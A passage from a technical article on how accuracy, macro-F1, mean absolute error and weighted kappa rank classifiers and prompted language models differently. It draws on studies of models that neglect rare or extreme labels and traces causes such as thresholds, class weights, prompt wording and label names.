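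The paper attributes the first result to always predicting "earn", but this can't fully explain it. A model that assigned only that topic could score at most 5.0 on macro-F1 because of the ceiling for omitted labels. LLaDA scored higher, so it must also have got some other topics right.

A change of wording had the opposite effect on LLaDA's Instruct version, which was further trained to follow instructions. The researchers first asked whether an article "expresses" a topic, then whether the topic is its main one. Average micro-F1 over three runs rose from 62.8 to 78.1 with the new question, but macro-F1 stayed at about 66 and so gave no reason to prefer it.

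The same study also allows a comparison between LLaDA-Instruct and a fine-tuned BERT on six datasets. Each cell gives micro-F1 and then macro-F1:

| Dataset | Possible labels | BERT | LLaDA-Instruct | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions (Reddit comments) | 28 | 39.2 / 7.1 | 26.6 / 22.4 | No |
| Reuters (news) | 20 | 83.5 / 34.0 | 60.6 / 67.2 | No |
| EURLEX57K (EU law) | 100 | 24.0 / 3.6 | 11.9 / 9.2 | No |
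| ECtHR (human-rights cases) | 10 | 63.9 / 49.4 | 48.8 / 43.3 | Yes |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 6 | 73.6 / 40.4 | 37.9 / 20.5 | Yes |
| AAPD (paper abstracts) | 54 | 67.9 / 43.4 | 8.5 / 8.4 | Yes |

BERT leads on micro-F1 on every dataset but trails on macro-F1 on three of them. This pattern does not hold for all fine-tuned encoders. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT trained with the same settings, beat LLaDA-Instruct on both scores on Reuters, with a micro-F1 of 89.4 and a macro-F1 of 77.6.

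The choice of thresholds also affects the comparison. A threshold is the probability above which a model's answer for a label counts as yes, and the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the highest micro-F1 on 200 validation examples. Thresholds chosen for macro-F1 might have given different macro scores and a different ranking of the models. Most of the results also come from a single run, although the collapse on "earn" is too large for variation between runs to matter much.

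### The most accurate system in SemEval-2017

The choice of score already affected rankings before today's language models. SemEval is a series of competitions in language processing, and in 2017 one of its tasks was to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The organisers ranked 37 systems by macro recall. Opitz re-scored them with other measures and printed the results for the eight best. The table shows the two official winners, A and B, and the most accurate of the eight, E, in percent:

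| System | Accuracy | Macro recall | Macro-F1 | Recall, class 1 | Recall, class 2 | Recall, class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65.1 | 68.1 | 65.4 | 82.9 | 51.2 | 70.2 |
| B | 65.8 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 87.8 | 51.4 | 65.2 |
| E | 66.4 | 66.9 | 66.0 | 69.8 | 64.0 | 66.8 |

E ranks first on accuracy and fifth on macro recall, while A ranks fifth on accuracy and ties for first on macro recall. E also ties with B and one other system for first on macro-F1, so switching from accuracy to a macro score does not always lower its rank.

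No system here ignores a class. Accuracy weights these recalls by class shares, so we can calculate the shares as about 32%, 49% and 19%. E has higher accuracy than the winners, A and B, because it does much better on the second class, which holds nearly half of the tweets. It does worse than both on the first class, and its macro recall is lower. E's recalls are also much more even, differing by at most 5.8 points, compared with 31.7 for A and 36.4 for B. Opitz suggests that E may be the better choice for someone who wants reliable performance but doesn't know how common each class will be.

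However, the eight systems are within 3.1 points of each other on accuracy and 3.6 on macro recall, so the order could easily have been different on another set of tweets.

### Small reversals

In the BEA 2025 shared task, teams built systems to classify whether an AI tutor's reply had identified a student's mistake, using the labels "yes", "to some extent" and "no". *BD at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a system combining several encoders that had higher accuracy than the winner (0.877) but lower macro-F1 (0.711 against 0.718), and finished fifth of 44. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (2025) gives a main leaderboard for each part of the competition and separate top-five lists for the secondary scores, so readers can see when the order changes.

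Accuracy and macro-F1 can also rank prompting methods differently. *TransMode-LLM* (2026) used language models to predict how people travel. For the more advanced models, prompts without examples gave higher accuracy and weighted F1, while prompts with a few examples gave slightly higher macro-F1. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, adding examples improved both accuracy and macro-F1. In one setting, the relative increase was 28.6% for accuracy and 124% for macro-F1.

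*Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on product feedback, using 50 groups of comments and the 250 single comments in them. With five sentiment classes, accuracy and macro-F1 rank the four combinations of model and input in the same order. With three classes, the bottom two change places. GPT-4o-mini had higher accuracy on single comments (0.896 versus 0.880 on groups) but lower macro-F1 (0.74 versus 0.77). The two inputs are different test items, so this isn't a clean comparison of models. The counts are also small, with only one of the 50 groups "negative" on the five-class scale. GPT-4o-mini labeled that group "neutral". A correct label would have raised its five-class macro-F1 on groups from 0.62 to 0.77 but its accuracy by only 0.02.

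### Comparisons in which the order stays the same

A model's macro-F1 is often far below its accuracy even when both metrics rank the models in the same order. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025), which tested referrals to hospital departments, found several models with competitive accuracy but much lower macro-F1, and attributed the gap to a bias towards the busiest departments. *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* (2026) had models mark whether a theme was present in a text. The model that performed best on the most themes had an accuracy of 86.5%, with an F1 of 91.6% for absent themes but only 38.0% for present ones.

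In the YouTube study, fine-tuning raised both scores. On health and fitness comments, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 78.0% and macro-F1 from 0.439 to 0.606. The gains were smaller on beauty and fashion comments, where accuracy rose from 81.1% to 85.0% and macro-F1 from 0.733 to 0.761. Negative comments remained the hardest class for both fine-tuned models, so improving on both scores does not mean a model has stopped neglecting a class.

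The rankings can agree even when the classes are very unequal. Post, Bontempo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structured Meaning Representations with Aspect Classification*, asked models to label how events unfold in time, for example as a lasting state or a completed action. Their dataset has seven labels, whose counts range from 18 to 514. The test set contains 254 events:

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
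|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 mini, no examples | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 mini, three examples per label | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Small classifier using Llama's internal representations | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three examples per label | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Accuracy and macro-F1 rank the models in the same order, except that the two GPT-5 mini prompts tie on accuracy. All other adjacent entries in the table differ by at least six points on accuracy. For macro-F1 to reverse one of these pairs, the less accurate model would need results on rare labels good enough to offset many more errors on common ones.

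## Why models stop predicting some classes

Most classifiers give each item the label with the highest probability. This rule gets the most items right on average, but it can leave a rare label unused even when the probabilities are accurate. Prompted models also leave labels unused, often for reasons unrelated to how common each class is in the test set.

### The rule that maximises accuracy

If a model labels a text $k$, it is right with probability $\eta_k$, the chance that the text belongs to class $k$. Picking the label with the highest $\eta_k$ for every text therefore maximises expected accuracy. By Bayes' rule, $\eta_k$ is proportional to the class's share of texts, $\pi_k$, multiplied by how often such a text occurs within class $k$ (the likelihood).

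In the five-point example, 330 reviews were positive and 40 were very positive. "Very positive" beats "positive" only if

$$40 \times P(\text{text}\mid\text{very positive}) > 330 \times P(\text{text}\mid\text{positive})$$

so the text must be more than 330/40, or 8.25, times likelier under "very positive".

Suppose the most enthusiastic wording is only five times as common in very positive reviews as in positive ones. If we ignore the other three labels, a review with that wording has a 38% chance of being very positive, up from 11% before we read it. "Positive" is still more likely, as it is for every less enthusiastic review, so the model never predicts "very positive". The model's probabilities contain useful information about the class, but outputting only the most likely label discards it.

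The best label depends on the loss assigned to each error. *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (2022) gives the general rule of choosing the label with the lowest expected loss. Accuracy assigns every error the same loss. Macro recall divides the loss for missing an item by the share of its class, so the best label is the one with the highest $\eta_k/\pi_k$. The likelihood ratio needed to choose "very positive" over "positive" therefore falls from 8.25 to 1.

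When errors are measured by their distance on the scale, the best label is the median of the model's probability distribution. If a review has a 45% chance of being very positive, 30% of being positive and 25% of being neutral, "very positive" is the most likely label, but "positive" has the lower expected error, at 0.70 steps compared with 0.80. An end label minimizes expected error only if it has at least half the probability, so a model that minimizes this error will predict the end labels less often than one that maximizes accuracy.

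### The rule that maximises F1

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) derives the probability threshold above which a model should answer yes to maximise F1 on a single yes-or-no label. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the items given a probability of 30% have the label, the best threshold is half the highest F1 the model can reach. If that F1 is 0.60, the model should answer yes whenever the probability is above 30%. For a difficult label with a best F1 of 0.20, the threshold is 10%. F1 can't exceed 1, so the best threshold for F1 is never above 50%, the threshold that maximises accuracy.

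The best answer for one item therefore depends on the other items in the test set. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a 10% probability gets the label if no other item has a higher probability. But if many other items each have a 50% probability, the best F1 is about two thirds and the threshold is about one third, so the same item does not get the label.

When each item gets exactly one label, the labels compete. Let $Z_k$ again be the predictions and support of class $k$ added together. Giving one more item the label $k$ adds $\eta_k$ expected correct answers and one prediction, which changes macro-F1 by approximately

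$$\frac{2}{K}\cdot\frac{\eta_k - F1_k/2}{Z_k}$$

The best label is the one that maximizes this formula, whose numerator contains the threshold of half the F1. For models A and B, the formula gives the same thresholds as the earlier calculation.

The formula is circular because $F1_k$ and $Z_k$ depend on the predictions it is used to choose. *Consistent algorithms for multi-label classification with macro-at-k metrics* (2024) proves a similar result for models that assign a fixed number of labels to each item. Under mild assumptions, the best classifier ranks the labels by a linear function of their probabilities, but the coefficients depend on that classifier's confusion matrix. In practice, an algorithm has to start with some predictions, calculate the coefficients, predict again and repeat.

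A low threshold can also make a model predict a rare label too often. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a model gives every item the same probability for a label, assigning the label to every item maximises expected F1. For a label that applies to 4% of items, this gives an F1 of only 0.08, but assigning it to none gives zero. They found such over-prediction when tagging medical articles with 26,853 possible labels. If a model has lost the features it needs to recognise the rare labels, the thresholds that maximise macro-F1 make it assign those labels often.

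### Training on few examples

Fine-tuned models learn their probabilities from labelled examples. Standard training minimises a loss averaged over all examples, so a class with few examples has little influence on what the model learns. This was the case for the strong labels, which NEPSEE's encoders handled poorly.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tracks this process in a small network trained on images of handwritten digits. Two classes had 100 training images each and two had 10. With the standard loss, the network could tell the large classes apart by step 40 and separate large classes from small ones by step 150. It could not tell the two small classes apart until step 183. When the researchers weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency, the network had improved on all four classes by step 70.

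The step at which training stops therefore affects accuracy and macro-F1 differently. A network that classifies the large classes perfectly but assigns all 20 images from the small classes to one of the large ones has a training accuracy of 0.91 but a macro-F1 of only about 0.48. Further training can add at most 0.09 to accuracy but about 0.52 to macro-F1. Researchers often save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the best score on validation data. They have a much stronger reason to keep training until the model learns the small classes if they choose by macro-F1 rather than accuracy. The *BD at BEA 2025 Shared Task* system, for example, stopped training when validation macro-F1 had not improved for two passes through the data.

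In the mathematical model that Zhao and Thrampoulidis use to explain the experiment, a network learns a pattern in the labels at a speed proportional to the pattern's strength. Patterns that separate large classes are stronger than those that separate small ones by a factor equal to the square root of the imbalance ratio, so with a ratio of 10 the network learns them about three times as fast. Weighting classes by the inverse square root of their frequency makes the speeds equal. But with or without weights, a network large enough to fit all its training labels ends up at the same solution. This agrees with earlier experiments in which class weights helped early in training but had little effect by the end. The model covers only the fit to training examples, and a network that fits all ten images of a class can still fail to recognise new ones.

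Class weights can also be applied after training. *Consistent Classification with Generalized Metrics* (2019) describes both approaches: training on a weighted loss, or training normally and then multiplying each estimated probability by a class weight before choosing the highest. If the probabilities are accurate, both lower the bar for the rare label in the same way. For "very positive" against "positive", the effect is:

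| Class weights | Weight of "very positive" relative to "positive" | Likelihood ratio needed to win |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8.25 |
| Inverse square root of frequency | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| Inverse frequency | 8.25 | 1 |

Inverse-frequency weights maximise macro recall, which ignores precision, so they can produce more false alarms than is best for macro-F1. *BD at BEA 2025 Shared Task* started from inverse frequencies and then adjusted the weights by hand, using 1.0 for "no", 3.0 for "to some extent" and 0.5 for "yes" on one of its tasks. It reports that weighting improved macro-F1 because the model predicted the smaller classes more often.

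*When Better Means Worse*, a post from a 2026 course at Central European University, shows the harm this can do. The author fine-tuned ModernBERT, an encoder, to sort 58,000 consumer complaints into 113 categories, with and without class weights. The rarest category got 3.6 times the weight of the most common one.

| | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Classes with an F1 of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 55.4% | 0.199 | 49 |
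| Class weights | 50.2% | 0.216 | 39 |

The gain in macro-F1 came from predicting more of the classes. Among classes with an F1 above zero, the average F1 fell slightly, from 0.35 to 0.33. The gain is also fragile. Some classes have only one validation example, so a single changed answer can move a class's F1 from 0 to 1, and two such changes would account for the whole gain. The five-point fall in accuracy, by contrast, involves many complaints.

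Class weights may help most where examples are fewest. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared six loss functions for identifying cell types. Among 19 rare types, those with fewer training examples gained more from a change of loss (a correlation of −0.77 with the logarithm of the number of examples). However, the paper used the best of the six losses for each type, which inflates the gains where scores are noisy, as they tend to be for the smallest types. It also left out four types whose F1 stayed below 0.2 under every loss. Weights can make a model predict a class more often, but they can't help much if the model can't distinguish that class from similar ones.

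### Clock drawings with balanced scores

Prompted models have usually not been trained on the task's dataset, but their predictions may still reflect how often each label appears in their general training data, which may not match its frequency in the test set.

In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) tested multimodal language models on a task with classes of nearly equal size. In the Clock Drawing Test, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment, a person draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a rater scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers used 597 drawings from a study of older Americans, with 100 for each score from 1 to 5 and all 97 available drawings with a score of 0. They showed each drawing to GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet with a description of all six scores, and asked for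 a single number.

GPT-5 gave the correct score to 35% of the 97 items with a true score of 0 and scored 57 of them as 1. It gave the correct score to 22% of the 100 items with a true score of 5 and scored 60 of them as 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only 3 of those 100 items. Most errors were small, and 92% of GPT-5's scores were within one point of the true score.

The test set was balanced, so imbalance in it cannot explain these results. Avoiding the ends of the scale did not help accuracy either. A model that never answers 5 here gets a sixth of the drawings wrong, whereas a model that never answers "very positive" in the five-point review example gets only 4% of the items wrong.

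Some movement towards the middle is unavoidable, because a rater who misjudges a 0 can only score it too high and one who misjudges a 5 can only score it too low. The researchers therefore compared GPT-5 with a vision model they had fine-tuned on clock drawings. GPT-5 made errors towards the middle on 34.0% of drawings, compared with 25.6% for the fine-tuned model. GPT-5's average score also rose less steeply with the true score, with a slope 0.049 lower than the fine-tuned model's (95% interval 0.002 to 0.096). The difference between the two models is therefore real but modest, and much smaller than the figures for the two end scores suggest.

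The confusion matrix suggests different problems at the two ends of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about 34 of the 97 true zeros but only 2 of the 100 true ones. It could tell these classes apart quite well but rarely gave a 0, so a lower threshold should help. At the top, it gave a 5 to 26 of the 100 true fours and only 22 of the 100 true fives, so its use of the top score carried almost no information about which drawings deserved it. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can perceive the difference but tends not to give extreme scores. That explanation fits the counts less well, because if GPT-5 recognised fives but was reluctant to give a 5, true fives should still get one more often than true fours.

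The researchers then changed the prompt in two ways. They added 30 scored drawings, five for each score, and separately tried a version with all the medical language removed:

| Prompt for GPT-5 | Correct zeros | Correct fives | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35% | 22% | 0.67 |
| With 30 scored examples | 41% | 52% | 0.56 |
| Without medical terms | 37% | 5% | 0.82 |

The examples helped much more at the top of the scale, as we would expect if GPT-5 had lacked information about where the raters drew the line between 4 and 5. But GPT-5 still gave the wrong score to more than half the zeros and almost half the fives. Removing the medical terms tested whether they made the model less likely to give a serious verdict. Results at the top got worse, which is evidence against that explanation. A second set of 386 drawings from Thailand showed the same pattern of errors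 towards the middle of the scale.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly, may have passed on the human habit of avoiding extreme scores. This is a hypothesis, since they did not compare a model before and after such training. The balanced test set also doesn't rule out expectations that a model acquired from its original training text.

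### Labels for unclear cases

Some prompts specify a default label for unclear cases. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. The instructions were to label unclear cases "other", "neutral" or "no", depending on the task, and to "prioritize neutral labeling where appropriate". Across the dataset, 65.3% of sentiment labels were neutral, and 95.4% of comments were labeled "no" for hatefulness and 96.4% for sarcasm.

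Human annotators also labelled 500 of the comments. On average, the models missed 79.9% of the 46 comments that the humans called hateful and 75.0% of the 35 that they called sarcastic. The models' use of the labels varied widely:

| Label | Humans | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |

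Pramanik and colleagues attribute this pattern to the instructions and argue that the instructions override differences between models. The table doesn't show that models behave alike under the same instructions, since Claude called 173 comments neutral and Grok called 470 neutral. Claude used "neutral" much less than the humans did and chose "negative" 231 times, compared with their 90. The instructions are a plausible cause of the pattern, but this is untested because the researchers did not run the models without the rule for unclear cases.

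The human labels are also a weak reference. The annotators followed the same rule, so some of their "neutral" and "no" labels may be defaults too. Sarcasm is hard to judge, yet the study doesn't report how often the annotators agreed. The miss rates are based on only 46 and 35 comments, and the study's text and tables give different figures for how much the models under-used "hateful" and "sarcastic". The evidence is enough to show that three of the four models used these two labels much less than the humans did, but the exact miss rates are uncertain.

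Agreement between models does not reveal this problem. On comments that all four models labelled, they all answered "no" for sarcasm about 96% of the time and never all answered "yes". Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was approximately zero. Models trained on such labels can also have this problem. The researchers trained smaller models on these labels and tested three of them against human sarcasm labels. All three had a macro-F1 of 0.48 and an accuracy of 0.93 or 0.94. Always answering "no" would give a macro-F1 of 0.48 and an accuracy of 0.93.

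Models can overuse a neutral label even without such a rule. Vidigal (2026), in *From TextBlob to LLM Agents*, used sentiment models to predict customer satisfaction from about 2,500 comments on technical support tickets. A system that handled several tasks at once labelled 69% of the comments neutral. With a prompt for sentiment alone, the share fell to 22%, and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect predictions, rose from −0.018 to 0.347.

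Part of that rise may come from choosing the best model, because 0.347, from Gemini 3 Flash, was the highest score among 12 dedicated systems. The choice of model matters, since 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's labels were still neutral in a dedicated system. Vidigal sees this as consistent with an "alignment tax", a loss of ability caused by training a model to behave well, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training. Some neutral labels may also have been fair readings of the text. All 12 systems missed about 38% of dissatisfied customers, whose comments were administrative requests without emotional language.

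### Label order, numbering and scale length

The numbers attached to a scale can also change which labels a model chooses. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on 200 film-review sentences, reversing a five-point sentiment scale so that 1 meant very positive and 5 very negative. They relabeled the worked examples to match. After they converted the answers back to the original scale, between 8.5% (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick) of a model's answers had changed.

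Some of these changes could be ordinary variation, so the researchers also ran the same prompt twice with random sampling on. Repeating the prompt changed between 0% and 16% of answers. For six of the ten models, reversing the scale changed significantly more answers than repeating the prompt did.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, made a similar comparison for seven models used as judges, which grade other models' answers. Reversing the scale lowered agreement more than repetition did in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by over two percentage points more in 30 of them. When grading summaries, Gemma 4 gave the same score 97.7% of the time on repetition but only 80.8% after reversal. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. The numbering affected Gemma much more, which agreement after reversal alone doesn't show.

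Other changes to the scale have similar effects. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) asked five models to score texts on 16 scales. The scales differed in whether they had more or fewer points (from 3 to 21), allowed only whole numbers, and included negative numbers. They rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1 and divided that range into three equal categories. Changing one feature of the scale moved about 20% of texts to another category. Depending on the feature, the share was 29% to 40% for toxicity and 8% to 10% for sentiment. These figures include any variation between repeated runs. A detailed rubric made almost no difference.

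The toxicity results suggest that a scale's numbering can leave a category nearly empty. Jo and colleagues found that models seemed to use 0 to mean "not toxic", even on scales where 0 was the midpoint. On a scale from −2 to +2, a harmless comment scored 0 counts as moderately toxic, so the lowest category loses comments that belong there. The researchers recommend avoiding negative numbers for qualities that run from absent to strong.

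Wang and colleagues got better results with shorter scales. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reducing five classes to three raised accuracy by 25 points, and reducing them to two raised it by 44. The share of answers that changed when the labels were reversed also fell, by 16 points with three classes and 17 with two. But random guessing is also more accurate with fewer labels, rising from 20% correct with five equal classes to 33% with three and 50% with two. A shorter scale can also avoid the problem of predicting intensity classes by removing them.

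These percentages don't show which labels a model stopped using, because a change from "positive" to "neutral" counts the same as a change from "very positive" to another label. Identifying the unused labels also requires each label's share of the predictions under each version of the scale.

### Label words and worked examples

The words used as labels can have a much larger effect than their numbering. Guo and Yuan isolated the effect of wording by keeping the same film-review examples and replacing "positive" and "negative" with ten other pairs of opposites. All five models used both labels in reasonable proportions when the labels were "strong" and "weak", but with "kind" and "cruel", four of the five answered "kind" to almost every query when the prompt contained eight examples.

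The study included three diffusion models and two that write from left to right, and both types collapsed. The diffusion models did not all collapse on the same words. With 12 examples in one arrangement, LLaDA collapsed on six of the ten pairs, but iLLaDA, a separately trained diffusion model, collapsed on none. Architecture alone therefore can't explain the collapse.

Much of the bias existed before the models were given any examples. Guo and Yuan measured which of the two words each model favoured when given only the query. In 33 of 45 cases of collapse, the model later overused that word. Word frequency did not explain the preference. When one word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, the models favoured the more common word in only 7 of 14 cases.

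The order of the examples affected the models' answers for some pairs. With "ancient" and "modern", three models answered "ancient" almost every time when positive and negative examples alternated, while all five mostly answered "modern" when the examples were grouped by label. For "circle" and "square", no arrangement prevented collapse.

Calibration can show whether a collapsed model still distinguishes between the texts. Batch calibration takes the difference between the two labels' log-probabilities for each text and subtracts the average difference over the test batch. This shifts every text's score by the same amount, as a change of threshold would. It rebalanced the predicted labels in all 45 collapsed cases but restored accuracy in only 36. In those 36, a preference for one label word had hidden useful information that the model still had about the texts. In the other nine, the predicted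 labels still had little relation to the texts.

Calibration does not fix every problem with labels. Wang and colleagues tried two other calibration methods on their sentiment scales, and neither reduced the effect of reversing the numbers.

### Tests that separate the causes

If a model almost never predicts "very positive", a balanced test set shows whether this is simply because few texts fit the label. On a five-point scale, each label should make up about 20% of the predictions on the balanced set. If the share for "very positive" is still close to zero, the model is missing texts that should get the label. Balancing the set doesn't change the model's answer to any given text, so recall on each class should stay about the same, but there are now enough extreme texts to measure it reliably.

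Training data can be imbalanced even when the test set is balanced. To test the effect of that imbalance, researchers can retrain a fine-tuned model with more examples of the rare class, or apply new class weights to its probabilities. If the new weights restore recall without adding many false positives, the model could already recognise the class, but the threshold for predicting it was too high. If false positives rise as fast as correct predictions, the model probably can't distinguish the class from its neighbours.

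Researchers can test the effect of the instructions by changing the prompt while keeping the model, texts and labels the same. They can remove a rule for unclear cases, ask for one judgement at a time or add examples. Running the original prompt twice shows how much the results vary without any change to the prompt, and only larger differences count as evidence that the prompt matters.

Changing the labels tests whether the problem is a label's name or its meaning. If a model stops predicting the positive class when its label changes from "positive" to "strong", the word matters. Reversing a five-point scale is less informative when a model avoids both ends, because "very positive" and "very negative" only swap the numbers 1 and 5. A model that avoids those numbers gives the same results as one that avoids extreme verdicts. Replacing the numbers with words or arbitrary letters separates the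 two explanations, because there are then no end numbers to avoid.

If the model still never predicts the classes at the ends of the scale after all these changes, the cause is more likely to be what it learned. Testing whether preference training is responsible would require comparing versions of the same model from before and after that training, with the same texts, prompt and labels.

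## Measuring errors between neighbouring labels

Unlike accuracy and macro-F1, measures that use the order of the labels penalise a near miss less than a distant one. This can make it harder to notice that a model avoids the ends of the scale, because a model that never predicts "very positive" usually predicts the neighbouring label instead.

In the formulas below, the labels are numbered from 1 to $K$, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of items with true label $i$ and predicted label $j$. The size of an error is $|i-j|$ steps. Models A and B make only one-step errors.

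### Counting steps

Within-one accuracy is the share of predictions at most one step from the true label:

$$\text{within-one accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{|i-j|\le 1} n_{ij}$$

Within-one-step accuracy counts one-step errors as correct and treats all larger errors as equally bad. A and B both score 100%. Always answering "neutral" would score 93% on the same reviews, and always choosing the middle label on a three-point scale would score 100%. In the clock-drawing study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 and the fine-tuned vision model scored almost the same (92% and 91%), although GPT-5 mislabelled most of the drawings at both ends of the scale.

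*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports within-one agreement alongside a kappa statistic because human and model scores both bunched near their averages, which can distort kappa. But bunching also makes within-one agreement easier to reach, so a high value is then weak evidence.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average number of steps between the predicted and true labels, so lower is better:

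$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}|i-j|\,n_{ij}$$

MAE gives every step between neighbouring labels equal weight. A scores 0.190 and B scores 0.202. Lower is better, so A does better on MAE even though it never predicts the labels at the ends of the scale. When every error is one step, MAE equals one minus accuracy, so the two metrics must rank models in the same order.

A constant answer can have a lower MAE than a trained model. Baccianella, Esuli and Sebastiani (2009), in *Evaluation Measures for Ordinal Regression*, predicted star ratings from hotel reviews, of which 45% had five stars and 3.9% had one. Giving every review four stars produced a lower MAE than giving every review five, the most common rating, because four is closer to all the lower ratings. On overall ratings, the trained model's MAE was only slightly lower than that of the best constant answer (0.621 against 0.631).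 On ratings for value, the trained model's MAE was higher (0.847 against 0.756).

Pinheiro and Blau (2026), in *Generating health variables for a synthetic population of Santa Catarina, Brazil*, found a similar pattern with conventional classifiers that predicted self-rated health on a five-point scale. Of their five methods, a support vector machine had the highest accuracy (0.536) and the lowest MAE (about 0.51 steps) but also the lowest macro-F1 (0.185). On accuracy and MAE, it was hardly better than always answering "good", which would have scored about 0.53 and 0.52.

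### Averaging the error by class

Baccianella and colleagues proposed calculating the mean error separately for each true class and then averaging over the classes:

$$\text{class-averaged MAE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \frac{1}{s_i}\sum_j |i-j|\,n_{ij}$$

| True class | Mean error, Model A | Mean error, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 1.000 | 0.333 |
| Negative | 0.150 | 0.275 |
| Neutral | 0.125 | 0.125 |
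| Positive | 0.121 | 0.227 |
| Very positive | 1.000 | 0.300 |
| **Average** | **0.479** | **0.252** |

B now leads clearly. A model that never predicts a class is off by at least one step on every example of that class, so omitting $m$ of the $K$ classes gives a class-averaged MAE of at least $m/K$. A therefore can't get below 0.40, however well it does on the middle classes. In the hotel data, the trained model also overtakes the best constant answer on value ratings, with a class-averaged MAE of 1.085 against 1.200.

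Class-averaged MAE still assumes equal steps between labels. Like macro recall, it averages over the true classes, so it does not reflect precision. B wrongly labels 35 positive reviews "very positive". These errors make up more than half of its "very positive" predictions but add only 0.02 to its score, because they are averaged over 330 positive reviews. Small classes also make the measure unstable. The test set of the Nepali benchmark NEPSEE has seven purely "strongly negative" sentences, and with a class that small, moving the prediction for one of them by one step changes a five-class average by 0.029.

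### Quadratic weighted kappa

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) squares the size of each error, so a two-step error counts four times as much as a one-step error. It then compares the total with the total expected if the model used each label equally often but assigned the labels at random:

$$\text{QWK} = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,n_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,s_ip_j/N}$$

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random assignment. Papers often divide the squared distances between labels by $(K-1)^2$, where $K$ is the number of labels, but this factor cancels out and doesn't change the score. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) uses QWK as its main measure of how well models sort test questions into easy, medium and hard, because it penalises larger disagreements more.

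For A, the observed total is 190 and the expected total is 1,351, which gives 0.859. For B, the totals are 202 and about 1,670, which gives 0.879. B makes more errors but scores higher because its predictions are more spread out, so assigning them at random would produce larger errors. With A's expected total, B would score 0.850, which is lower than A's score.

The choice of weights can also change which model scores higher. Kappa with linear weights, which uses $|i-j|$ instead of its square, is higher for B (0.795) than for A (0.785). Kappa without weights is higher for A (0.716) than for B (0.710). The quadratic values are the highest for both models. Warrens (2012), in *Cohen's quadratically weighted kappa is higher than linearly weighted kappa*, proves that quadratic weights give a higher value than linear ones when all errors are between neighbouring labels. A QWK of 0.86 is therefore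 not comparable with a linear kappa from another paper.

QWK also depends on the class shares, which affect both the observed and the expected disagreement, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* notes. If all five classes were the same size and A and B handled each class as before, their scores would be 0.827 and 0.932, and the gap between them would grow from 0.02 to 0.11. *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, by Albatarni and Elsayed, describes how QWK can be unstable or misleading under certain conditions of dataset size, class imbalance and score range.

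Sakai (2021), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measures for Ordinal Classification and Ordinal Quantification*, points out that weighted kappa is zero for any model that gives every item the same label, whichever label it is. If all the true labels are that label too, the expected disagreement is zero and QWK is undefined. Warrens also proves that on a scale with an odd number of points, correct answers in the middle category don't affect QWK if the true labels are symmetric. On a five-point sentiment scale, this means there are as many very negative items as very positive ones, and as many negative as positive. Adding a thousand correctly labelled neutral reviews to such a test set would raise accuracy but leave QWK unchanged.

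Kappa and MAE also need every answer to have a place on the scale. *MetaPersona* (2026), which predicts people's answers to survey questions, removes "unsure" responses before calculating its scores. In NEPSEE, QWK for the language models excludes sentences they didn't answer or answered with "don't know", whereas accuracy counts them as errors.

### Closeness without assumed distances

Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues (2020), in *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification*, set out three properties that a measure for ordered labels should have:

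- It should not assume distances between labels. Replacing the numbers 1, 2 and 3 with any other increasing numbers should leave the score unchanged.
- Moving a prediction closer to the true label should always improve the score.
- An error on an item from a small class should cost more than the same error on an item from a large one.

| Measure | No assumed distances | Credit for nearer guesses | More weight for small classes |
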